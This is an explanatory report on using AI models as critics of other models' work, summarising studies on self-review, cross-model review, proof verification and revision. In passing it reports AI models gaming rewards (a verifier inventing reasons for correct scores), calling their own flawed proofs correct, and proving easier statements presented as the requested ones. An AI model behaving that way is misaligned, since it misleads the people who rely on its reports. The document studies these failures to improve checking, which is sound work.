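Changing a critic's settings may help more than changing the model. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased its balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6. A vote among several low-effort reviews by the smaller gpt-oss-20b was hardly better than a single review. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic must work through a proof step by step, so one careful reading is more useful than several hurried ones.

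When the three models judged their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that a critic may not need to be as strong as the generator. However, the result shows only that the models did better than a critic that accepts every step. If 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, such a critic judges 60% of them correctly.

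### Combining reviews from two models

Someone who can run two reviews can use the same model for one and an outside model for the other. Song tested such pairs in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using the 30 pieces of work in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted 150 errors. Three outside models also reviewed the work in fresh contexts. When the critics saw only the finished work, their average results for a single review were as follows.

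| Critic | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the generator | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

None of the outside models had an F1 score reliably different from Claude's. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors but also made more reports that matched none of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, offered no clear advantage.

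The pairs differed more. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the planted errors (37.3%) and GPT-5.4 found 64 (42.7%). Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The mixed pair therefore outperformed the Claude pair by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22).

Two different critics will nearly always find more errors together than either finds alone. To judge how independent they are, one can compare the result with what two unrelated critics would find:

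- Share found by at least one = 0.373 + 0.427 − (0.373 × 0.427) = 0.641

Subtracting the product avoids double-counting the errors that both critics find. If their misses were independent, the pair would have found 64.1% of the errors, or about 96 instead of 85. Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected under independence. This extra overlap doesn't have to mean that they share misconceptions, because some of the planted errors may have been hard for any critic to find.

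A second review by the same model adds even less. The first Claude review found 56 errors, and the second added only eight new ones. Over all runs, two Claude reviews shared an average of 52% of their combined findings, compared with 46% for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review.

Capability could still explain much of the mixed pair's success. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one piece of work because a review had failed. In the remaining work, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The 4.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3. The study therefore supports adding a strong outside critic, but it doesn't show that the second review should come from the generator's own model.

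The exact percentages depend on which runs are paired. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 planted errors in its three runs, and the headline comparison uses the best of these. But even the worst mixed pair found 44.7% of the errors, more than the 42.7% found by the best Claude pair. GPT-5.4 may also have had an unfair advantage, because it ran in a program that could read files and Song has no record of which folder it could access. None of its reports mentioned the list of planted errors.

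A more important limitation is that planted errors do not come from the generator's misconceptions, so the experiment does not test the main reason for using a different model as critic, which is that it may not share those misconceptions. A different model might help more with errors the generator makes on its own.

The kind of work may matter too. On tutorials, every set-up with an outside model had a higher F1 (30 to 42%) than every set-up with Claude (17 to 25%). On code, the Claude critic that saw only the output scored highest (41%), ahead of GPT-5.4's best (37%). Song suggests that Claude may have understood the structure of its own code better. But each category contained only ten pieces of work, and the study did not test these differences for significance.

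An outside critic can also introduce its own errors. Song used a keyword search to sort the 1,995 reports from outside models that matched no planted error, and attributed 187 of them to gaps in the critic's knowledge. In 136 of those, the critic reported that a tool or feature used in the work did not exist. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, but the earlier example of a country that changed its voting age shows the same risk. If the generator uses the new voting age and the outside critic uses the old one, the critic will reject a correct answer key.

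A teacher who wants one review of an exam question, then, should use the most capable critic available, even if that model wrote the question. If the teacher wants two reviews, a strong model from another developer is a better second critic than the generator's model used again. These results give little support for adding a cheap outside model just because it is different.

### A case where every critic did badly

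Even strong outside critics can fail. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models as coding agents that could edit files and run programs. The agents worked through series of 20 requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Hidden tests checked whether the agents had completed each request, and the agents never saw the results.

The same ten models then acted as critics. The researchers took 109 wrong implementations by each model and matched each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every critic judged all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one, and could write and run its own tests. The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

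| Critic | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven of the ten critics were lenient and accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, were strict and rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, the critics' verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra caught the most wrong implementations, about 60%, but it rejected nearly as many correct ones. Half of its flags were false, which is the rate random flagging would give, since half of the implementations were wrong.

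The GPT models were more lenient towards their own code, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52% of other models'. They also rejected only 14 to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45 to 61% of other models'. They therefore raised many more flags when reviewing another model's code, but were hardly better at telling good code from bad.

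The critics did not know which model had written the code, so this leniency must come from something in the code itself. Perhaps a model interprets an unclear request the same way when it reviews code as when it writes it. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), models tested their own engineering programs, and in 28.5% of the cases where self-checking failed, the program and its test shared an error or an unverified assumption. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property in its program and then used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results.

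### How far missing information explains the failures

In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, a language model wrote each request from the hidden tests, so a test might check for something that the request omitted or stated unclearly. The critic could then need luck instead of skill to reach a correct verdict. An implementation also counted as wrong if it broke a test from an earlier request, and a critic can catch this only if it can tell which older behaviour had to stay.

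There is evidence that this happened at least sometimes. When four models wrote tests from a request alone, the original developers' code passed only 30 to 56% of the sets of tests. The models had either misread the request, made mistakes in the tests or settled an unclear point differently from the developers. Before the final benchmark, two models had also tried every request from the developers' own code, and on one request in five all their attempts failed, up to 16 between them.

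The researchers removed 14 series after finding hidden tests that depended on details of the developers' earlier code that no request had specified. They noticed the fault because a model failed these tests when building on its own code but passed them when building on the developers' code. Similar faults that this comparison did not reveal could remain.

Other evidence suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation. Models from three developers had to agree that each request gave enough detail, and the researchers had unclear ones rewritten or removed. That check was imperfect because the models could see the hidden tests, which makes it easier to read the intended meaning into a vague request, and no human had yet reviewed the requests for completeness. But when agents later reached the requests that neither model had solved, their pass rate was only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage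 points lower than on the other requests.

For each wrong implementation, the same model had also written one that passed the hidden tests. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses between two readings of the request, but the agents completed roughly 90 to 97% of requests when the code they were building on was correct.

The strongest evidence comes from telling agents that they had failed without saying why. They then repaired a third to a half of their failed requests in one attempt, while restarting on the same code without the message did not help. For many of the repaired requests, the agent must have had enough information to correct its code but not noticed that anything was wrong. The experiment cannot show whether the remaining failures were due to missing information, lack of skill or both.

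The researchers' choice of code also made the task hard. The agents usually submitted their work only after it had passed their own tests, so many of the easier errors were already gone. The researchers also controlled for difficulty by matching implementations of the same request. Khullar and colleagues did not, which may be one reason GPT-5 separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in their test. The results in *Built on Broken Assumptions* are therefore a better guide to reviewing code that an agent has already tested than a first draft.

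## Designing a check that does more than solve the task again

If judging an answer takes the same work as producing it, the critic can fail at the same step as the generator. *Verification Mirage* measured how often this happens with questions about medical images. Six open models answered questions from five collections, and each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context that contained only the image, the question and the answer.

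The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong, so they did little better than chance. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In a smaller comparison of five models, the share of wrong answers accepted was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for everyday ones, so 71.0% is probably too high for other tasks.

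All six models also showed the own-error effect, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, for example, its odds of accepting one are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise those odds to 3.48 for the model's own wrong answers, a 78% chance of acceptance. A ratio of 8.53 would raise the chance to 93%.

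Having the models answer the questions again with the first answer hidden, then comparing the results, caught fewer errors than simply asking for a verdict. This check accepted about 90% of wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it, and only about 8% of the new answers were correct.

Making the models rely more on the image didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers swapped each image for a similar one, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. The verdicts depended on the image, but not in a way that separated right answers from wrong ones. Marking the relevant part of each image with boxes from the original dataset didn't reliably improve the results.

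Extra information helped when it settled the question. In one test, five models judged claims about whether a marked box was in the left or right half of an image, or the upper or lower half. They were correct 48% of the time with no extra information, 44% when told the box's position on the irrelevant axis, and 57% when told its position on the relevant axis. Even 57% is low, since the position on the relevant axis is enough to determine whether the claim is true.

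### Testing the detail that separates two answers

The paper's remedy, MirageCheck, looks for a visual detail that would settle the question. It rechecks only the answers that the critic has already accepted. Suppose the model answered that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung. The check has three stages, all using the same model in fresh contexts:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, which supplies a rival, such as fluid around the right lung. A call that sees both answers but not the image turns the disagreement into a neutral question: on which side is the fluid?
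2. **Measure.** Another call sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It writes down what it observes.
3. **Bind.** A last call sees this observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. MirageCheck keeps the acceptance only if that is the original answer.

The rival answer doesn't count as a vote, since it may be wrong too. Its only job is to show what to look for.

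The table compares MirageCheck with an ordinary review and with the strongest alternative tested, in which the critic writes down its findings before seeing the answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of completeness and statistical specificity, so guessing scores 50%. The figures for rejected correct answers follow from the other two columns.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
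|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 72.9% | 16.0% | 55.5% |
| Findings written down first | 58.9% | 25.6% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38.0% | 61.2% |

MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers than an ordinary review, but it also rejected more than twice as many correct ones. Suppose the generator is right 41.2% of the time, the average in one of the paper's experiments. At the rates in the table, about 45% of the answers that pass an ordinary review would be correct, compared with about 52% of the answers that pass MirageCheck. That gain is far too small to make an accepted answer trustworthy. On the hardest collection, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was 51.8%, slightly below that of an ordinary review.

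The paper is inconsistent about the size of the improvement. Its results table implies that false acceptance was 19.4 points lower than with the strongest alternative, while the abstract gives 14.6. There is clearer evidence that all three stages matter, since removing any one of them raised false acceptance from 53% to between 69% and 72% on a subset of the questions.

For the exam question about the quadratic equation, the teacher can hide the answer key from the critic, ask it to substitute each of the four options into the equation, and compare the results with the key. The critic doesn't have to solve the equation again, so it is less likely to lose the same minus sign.

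### Listing suspected errors, then testing each one

A long proof has many more places where an error could occur than an exam question does. A critic has to check the whole proof without raising baseless objections. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) give these two jobs to separate model calls. In their system, OSVerify, a proposer lists suspected errors, aiming for completeness, and a validator tests each one, aiming for soundness.

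The proposer checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, splitting the text at suitable boundaries. Every call includes the full proof but focuses on the part being checked. The validator receives the problem, the proof and a single suspected error, and decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each suspected error. The share of "substantial" verdicts is that error's score, and the proof's score is the highest of these. OSVerify rejects the proof if its score reaches a set threshold.

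Taking the highest score makes sense because one fatal error invalidates a proof. But it also means that each baseless suspicion adds another chance of rejecting a valid proof, so a longer list of suspicions needs a better validator.

Nie and colleagues expected the split to work because testing a stated objection is easier than finding one. On research-level proofs, the open model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged one suspected error at a time. Some of the difference may come from suspicions that were easy to dismiss.

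OSVerify is designed for proofs that an expert will eventually read, where rejecting a valid proof could mean losing a discovery. Its evaluation therefore caps the share of valid proofs that the critic may reject, and compares how many invalid ones it catches within that limit. The table shows completeness with a cap of 5%, using gpt-oss-120b. The comparison method takes 16 separate verdicts on the whole proof and counts the votes to reject.

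| Method | Undergraduate competition | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The effect on an expert's workload depends on how rare valid proofs are:

- Proofs read per valid proof found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − completeness) ÷ (p × statistical specificity)

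Here p is the share of proofs that are valid. Suppose one proof in twenty is valid and the critic passes 95% of the valid ones. Based on the undergraduate figures, the expert then reads about 13 proofs to find each valid one with voting, 7 with OSVerify and 3 with the trained validator.

OSVerify also passes the equal-computation test that many critique methods fail. On the research-level proofs, it caught more invalid proofs than voting did at every token budget tested, counting the tokens used for splitting, listing and validating. The trained validator reached the same completeness as the untrained one with about a quarter of the computation.

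The exact percentages are less certain, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring, and the sets are small. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), a guide by one of OSVerify's developers, reports that the research set has 59 invalid proofs and 35 valid ones, so a 5% cap allows only one mistaken rejection. When the cap was zero, the untrained system caught none of the invalid undergraduate proofs, because any threshold that accepted every valid proof also accepted every invalid one. The system with the trained validator caught 85.8%.

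With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in real research. It reported mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed them, although the papers' main conclusions still held. Liu also describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review with Claude and GPT models found no errors in the draft, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places. These cases show that the method can find errors that ordinary reviews miss, but examples chosen by a system's developers can't show how often it does so.

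### Training a critic not to invent errors

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a similar division of labour into training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a critic of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier, and a second critic that reviews the first one's objections, the meta-verifier. They trained the two in stages:

1. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
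2. The researchers trained the verifier to list a proof's problems and then predict its score. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the predicted score and the mathematicians' score.
3. This left a loophole, because the reward ignored the list of problems. The verifier could give a flawed proof the right low score, invent the reasons and still earn full reward.
4. Mathematicians therefore scored a sample of the verifier's reviews according to whether the problems existed and justified the score. The researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict these ratings.
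5. They trained the verifier again, this time multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating. A review with the right score but a rating of 0.5 now earned half the reward.

The average rating of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. This suggests that the verifier invented fewer problems, but the evidence is indirect. The verifier had been trained to raise these ratings, which came from the meta-verifier, and they don't directly count invented problems.

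Shao and colleagues also trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could, however, use the verifier's objections to improve a proof.

They changed this by paying the generator for honesty:

- Reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

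The quality of the self-assessment depends on whether the generator predicted the right score and described real problems. A generator that writes a worthless proof earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect, but 0.24 if it describes the flaws accurately. After this training, the generator could pick out its better proofs. When it made 32 attempts at each problem, the verifier scored the attempts that the generator had rated highest well above the average. A generator's leniency towards its own proofs therefore comes at least partly from training, and training can reduce it.

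As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and so did useful examples for training the verifier. The researchers had the verifier review each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every review that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no review found a real problem, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

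### What tools add

All these checks still draw on what the model has learned. A tool can supply evidence from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or the text of a file the generator never read.

OpenAI's code reviewer can read all the files in a project's repository and run code, whereas earlier reviewers, including CriticGPT, saw only a short piece of code or the lines that had changed. The wider access helps when, for example, a programmer changes a function to return minutes instead of seconds. The new lines may look faultless, and the bug appears only in another file that still expects seconds. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 this access, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

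Changing the instructions alone usually raises completeness but lowers soundness, or the reverse. OpenAI favoured soundness in the version developers use, and trained that model further for the task. The researchers added repository access and code execution together, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

Authors change their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments when a person wrote the code, and after 46% when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of it. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so the lower figure could mean that the reviewer's comments are less sound on its own model's code, or that people who delegate the writing are less inclined to act on comments. In a separate test on known bugs, the share of bugs the reviewer caught fell faster on Codex's code than on human code as its reasoning budget was cut. That would fit the reviewer having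 more trouble catching its own model's errors, but the two sets of bugs may also have differed in difficulty.

Even an experienced programmer can misjudge a comment. In a talk about the project, Trębacz recalled several comments that had seemed wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour's investigation.

Some checks don't need a model. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) compared fixed programs with a critic model from a different company than the generator. For scientific reports, a program checked whether every number matched its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own data files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, data files and logs, because there was no mismatch. The critic flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

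A program and a critic also complemented each other on 140 faulty datasets. The program, built from the data's documentation, flagged 92, the critic flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The program raised no flags on clean data, while the critic flagged 2.9% of it. For the teacher, a few lines of code that substitute each option into the equation would reliably catch a wrong key or a second correct option, but would not detect that the question is on the wrong topic.

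### Dividing the checklist

A critic with a long list of things to check may check all of them badly. In *QED*, a system that writes and checks proofs for open research problems, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) repeatedly saw a single critic miss serious issues when it had to check everything at once, so they split the review in two.

One critic looks at the proof's structure. It compares the statement proved with the original problem word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier statement and present it as the one requested. It also checks that the proof covers every part of the problem, that each cited theorem exists and applies, and that the parts of the argument together prove the claim. Another critic goes through the proof step by step only if it passes this first check, so the system doesn't examine the details of a proof of the wrong theorem.

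With GPT-5.5 as the critic, QED accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts found all 17 correct. This is encouraging, but with so few acceptances, the true error rate among proofs it accepts could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid. An and colleagues did not compare the divided review with an undivided one, so we can't tell whether dividing the review contributed to the success.

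Dong gives more direct evidence that narrowing a critic's task matters. The critic reviewed programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the prompt opened with the whole problem, the critic flagged 87.7% of the defective programs over eight readings, but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a single step did not solve the entire problem. When the prompt identified the step as what to review, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. The critic missed more defective programs, but the gap between the rates nearly doubled, from 19 to 37 percentage points.

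### Reading the same work several times

A critic's replies vary, so another reading may catch an error that the last one missed. Dong measured this on short Python functions written by a small Claude model. The 110 defective functions had passed the tests the generator could see but failed hidden ones, so the obvious bugs were already gone. A GPT model read each function eight times in separate sessions.

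One reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions on average. Counting a function as flagged if any reading flagged it, eight readings together caught 30.0% of the defective functions and also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight would have caught about 60%, so the readings must have caught and missed many of the same defects. Pooling 20 readings from three groups of models caught 48.2% of the defective functions but flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

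Many of the missed defects may have been impossible to identify, even with more readings. The three groups of models missed 57 of the defective functions in every reading. Two models later reviewed these cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the task description did not settle what the hidden tests required.

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as repetition. Dong added one sentence telling the critic to look for what the visible tests did not cover. With that sentence, the critic flagged 25 of 56 defective functions in a single reading, up from 10. The share of correct functions it flagged also appeared to rise, by 12.5 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the extra flags led to more working code after revision.

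How many false flags repetition adds depends on which part of the review is repeated. If any flag from any reading counts, both real and false flags accumulate. OSVerify avoids some of this accumulation by repeating the validation of each suspected error and using the share of votes. When it was not allowed to reject any valid proofs, raising the number of votes from 10 to 30 increased its completeness on research-level proofs from 38.7% to 56.5%. A critic pass can therefore repeat the search to find more errors, then repeat the test of each finding to remove the false ones.

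### Why omissions are harder to find than contradictions

Repeating a review is least effective when the error is an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?*, models reviewed each flawed argument five times. They caught contradictions in every review and invented claims in 95.6% of reviews, but missing premises in only 28.4%. All five reviews together found 42.0% of the missing premises.

An omission is harder for a critic to catch than a contradiction, because it doesn't leave two statements on the page to compare. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about answer keys that list every acceptable answer. A reviewer can challenge a wrong answer in the key, but noticing that a right answer is missing requires thinking of that answer, which is the same work as writing the key. Models in the paper's tests detected planted extra answers six to seven times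 as often as planted omissions. They also raised many false alarms on intact keys. After subtracting these, the detection rates were 30 percentage points for extra answers and 9 for omissions, a ratio of just over three.

The same pattern appears in sets of formal rules, such as those for university admission. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) reports that models almost always found rules that contradicted each other. But the models found a missing rule in only 3 of 10 reviews of a set of 64 rules, and never when the rules were written as ordinary code or as a prompt.

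*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at noticing text removed from a document, and did worse when less was missing. They did substantially better when a placeholder marked each removal. The researchers take this as support for the idea that a model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to others in the text, has difficulty with gaps because they contain no token to attend to. But inserting the placeholders requires already knowing what is missing.

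The most detailed study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested critics on notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. It used pairs of notes that differed by one error and had critics score each note against the transcript. Across eight critic designs, the flawed note got the lower score at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically changed how often critics flagged notes, but did not make them usefully better at telling which notes had something missing.

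Detection improved when the researchers broke the search for omissions into concrete checks. The critic first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether the note contains each one. They tried this as a chain of separate calls and as one long prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

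When each consultation had one note, the single prompt found more omissions than the separate calls, at about a tenth of the cost. The separate calls raised fewer false flags, and each of their flags included the missing fact and how serious its absence was. Fox and colleagues estimated that about a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest from asking a yes-or-no question about each fact.

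Both methods still missed most omissions, especially when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere, as when a note left a finding out of the examination section but referred to it in the diagnosis. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial products, concludes that finding such failures remains mainly a job for human reviewers. It is less clear how much better people are. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but in *Critical or Compliant?* omissions were the hardest errors for people too.

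The teacher can do the same by turning the request into a list: four options, exactly one correct, a worked solution, whole-number coefficients. The critic then answers a separate question about each item instead of being asked whether anything is missing. This check depends on the list being complete. When Fox and colleagues had models extract facts from consultations they had written themselves, the models recovered 646 of the 650 facts the writers had recorded, so a model can make a nearly complete list when everything on it appears in a text. But a condition that the teacher assumed and never wrote down will be missing from both the list and the review.

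## Deciding what to do with a flagged output

When a critic flags an exam question, the teacher can discard it, ask for a new one, have a model revise it using the critique, or send it to a colleague or a stronger checker. Discarding the question requires only the critic's verdict, but revision also requires a model that can correct the error, and a model that can detect an error can't always correct it.

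Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested repair separately. They had five models answer four-option questions about mathematical reasoning, then told each model which of its answers were wrong, but not why. Guessing among the three remaining options would correct a third of them. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large corrected only 17%. The models are older, but the results show that even a correct verdict may not lead to a repair. A specific critique should help more. Liu cites earlier work in which models that had failed to find a reasoning error could often correct it once they knew where it was.

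*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examines what happened when models changed an answer during self-correction or a debate with other copies of themselves. In 14 combinations of model, problem set and method, 53 to 94% of the new answers were wrong. The researchers count every change as a detected error, although a model may also change an answer by chance. They also report that fewer than 2% of the changes replaced a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with a 9-point fall in accuracy in one of the debates.

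### When revision does more good than harm

Revision improves a set of outputs only if it repairs more wrong ones than it spoils right ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the change in accuracy as:

- Change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × γ

Here p is the share of outputs that were right before revision, c is the share of wrong outputs that revision repairs, and γ is the share of right outputs that it spoils. The change is positive when c is greater than γ × p ÷ (1 − p). If 75% of the outputs start out right, c must be more than 3 times γ. If 95% do, c must be more than 19 times γ, because there are fewer wrong outputs to repair and more right ones to spoil.

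The errors that remain may also be harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% over three rounds, while DeepSeek's reached 20% in the first round and rose no further. The comparison covers only three models, so this is more a plausible hypothesis than an established pattern.

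After a critic pass, only the flagged outputs go to revision, so the condition depends on the critic's soundness:

- Soundness × repair rate > (1 − soundness) × spoiling rate

Both rates now refer to flagged outputs. In the earlier invented example, the critic flagged 140 flawed questions and 80 good ones out of 1,000. Suppose revision repairs half of the flawed questions it receives and spoils a quarter of the good ones. It then repairs 70 and spoils 20, so the share of good questions rises from 80% to 85%. With the better generator, the critic flagged 35 flawed questions and 95 good ones. The same reviser repairs about 18 and spoils about 24, so the share of good questions falls from 95% to 94.4%. At these rates, revision raises the share of good questions only if more than a third of the flagged questions are flawed.

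A spoiling rate of a quarter is plausible. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them (8%). When the prompt also contained material written by another model, it broke 100 (28%).

The table compares the four actions in the invented example under three assumptions: new questions are as good as the first batch, nobody checks new or revised questions, and the person corrects every real flaw and dismisses every false flag.

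| What happens to flagged questions | Good questions, weaker generator | Good questions, better generator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% of 1,000 | 95.0% of 1,000 |
| Discard | 92.3% of 780 | 98.3% of 870 |
| Generate anew | 89.6% of 1,000 | 97.9% of 1,000 |
| Revise using the critique | 85.0% of 1,000 | 94.4% of 1,000 |
| Send to a person | 94.0% of 1,000 | 98.5% of 1,000 |

Revising a flagged question does worse than generating a new one because only 59% of the weaker generator's revised questions are good, compared with 80% of its new ones. Revision would do better if revised outputs were more likely to be good than new ones, which can happen when the flagged outputs answer hard questions that the generator keeps getting wrong, or when they are long and nearly right.

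Having a person check the flagged questions gives the best results but takes the most time. At five minutes per flag, checking the weaker generator's flagged questions takes about 18 hours, or 8 minutes for each flaw found. With the better generator, it takes about 11 hours, or 19 minutes for each flaw found.

### Why early self-correction failed

In 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became less accurate when they used their own judgment to decide which answers to change. The researchers prompted each model to answer a question, then to review its answer for problems, then to answer again in light of the review. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking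 the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards a wrong option.

GPT-4 had little room to improve on the math problems, since only nine of its 200 answers were wrong. Reitich points out that a net loss of eight means the model changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected at most nine. The published totals don't show the exact numbers, so a test of revision should record what happened to each output.

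Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so revision never changed a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. These gains don't show that revision would help in practice, because anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the model's answer.

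Another reported gain, in a writing task with set requirements, came about because the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after self-correction.

Later results are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their answers without outside help. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on reading comprehension but only 10 of 28 on school math. The largest gain in school math that Zhang highlights was for Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, raising its accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. The low starting accuracy suggests that the first prompt or its length limit had held the model back.

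Zhang also trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5 7B on reading comprehension, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For another model on a causal reasoning task, however, using the classifier left accuracy unchanged, while revising every answer would have added 27.6 points. Zhang calls these comparisons exploratory. Before automating revision, it is safer to test it on a sample with known answers and count how many outputs it corrects and how many it makes wrong.

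### Which answers get rejected, and which get repaired

A September 2026 study by Faizan Tanveer, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, carried out that count for every rejected answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer. Gemini revised each rejected solution once after receiving the critique. Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B each reviewed the same solutions.

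Gemini caught 85% of its wrong answers but rejected 18 of its 52 right ones (35%). The model gpt-oss-20b caught 56% of the wrong answers and rejected only one right one (2%).

| Result of the rejection | Gemini reviewing itself | gpt-oss-20b reviewing Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer unchanged | 9 | 3 |
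| Right answer spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Right answer unchanged | 15 | 1 |
| Total rejected | 59 | 28 |

Accuracy rose to 64% with gpt-oss-20b as reviewer and to 58% with self-review, though the increase with self-review could be due to chance. Llama rejected two answers, and neither changed.

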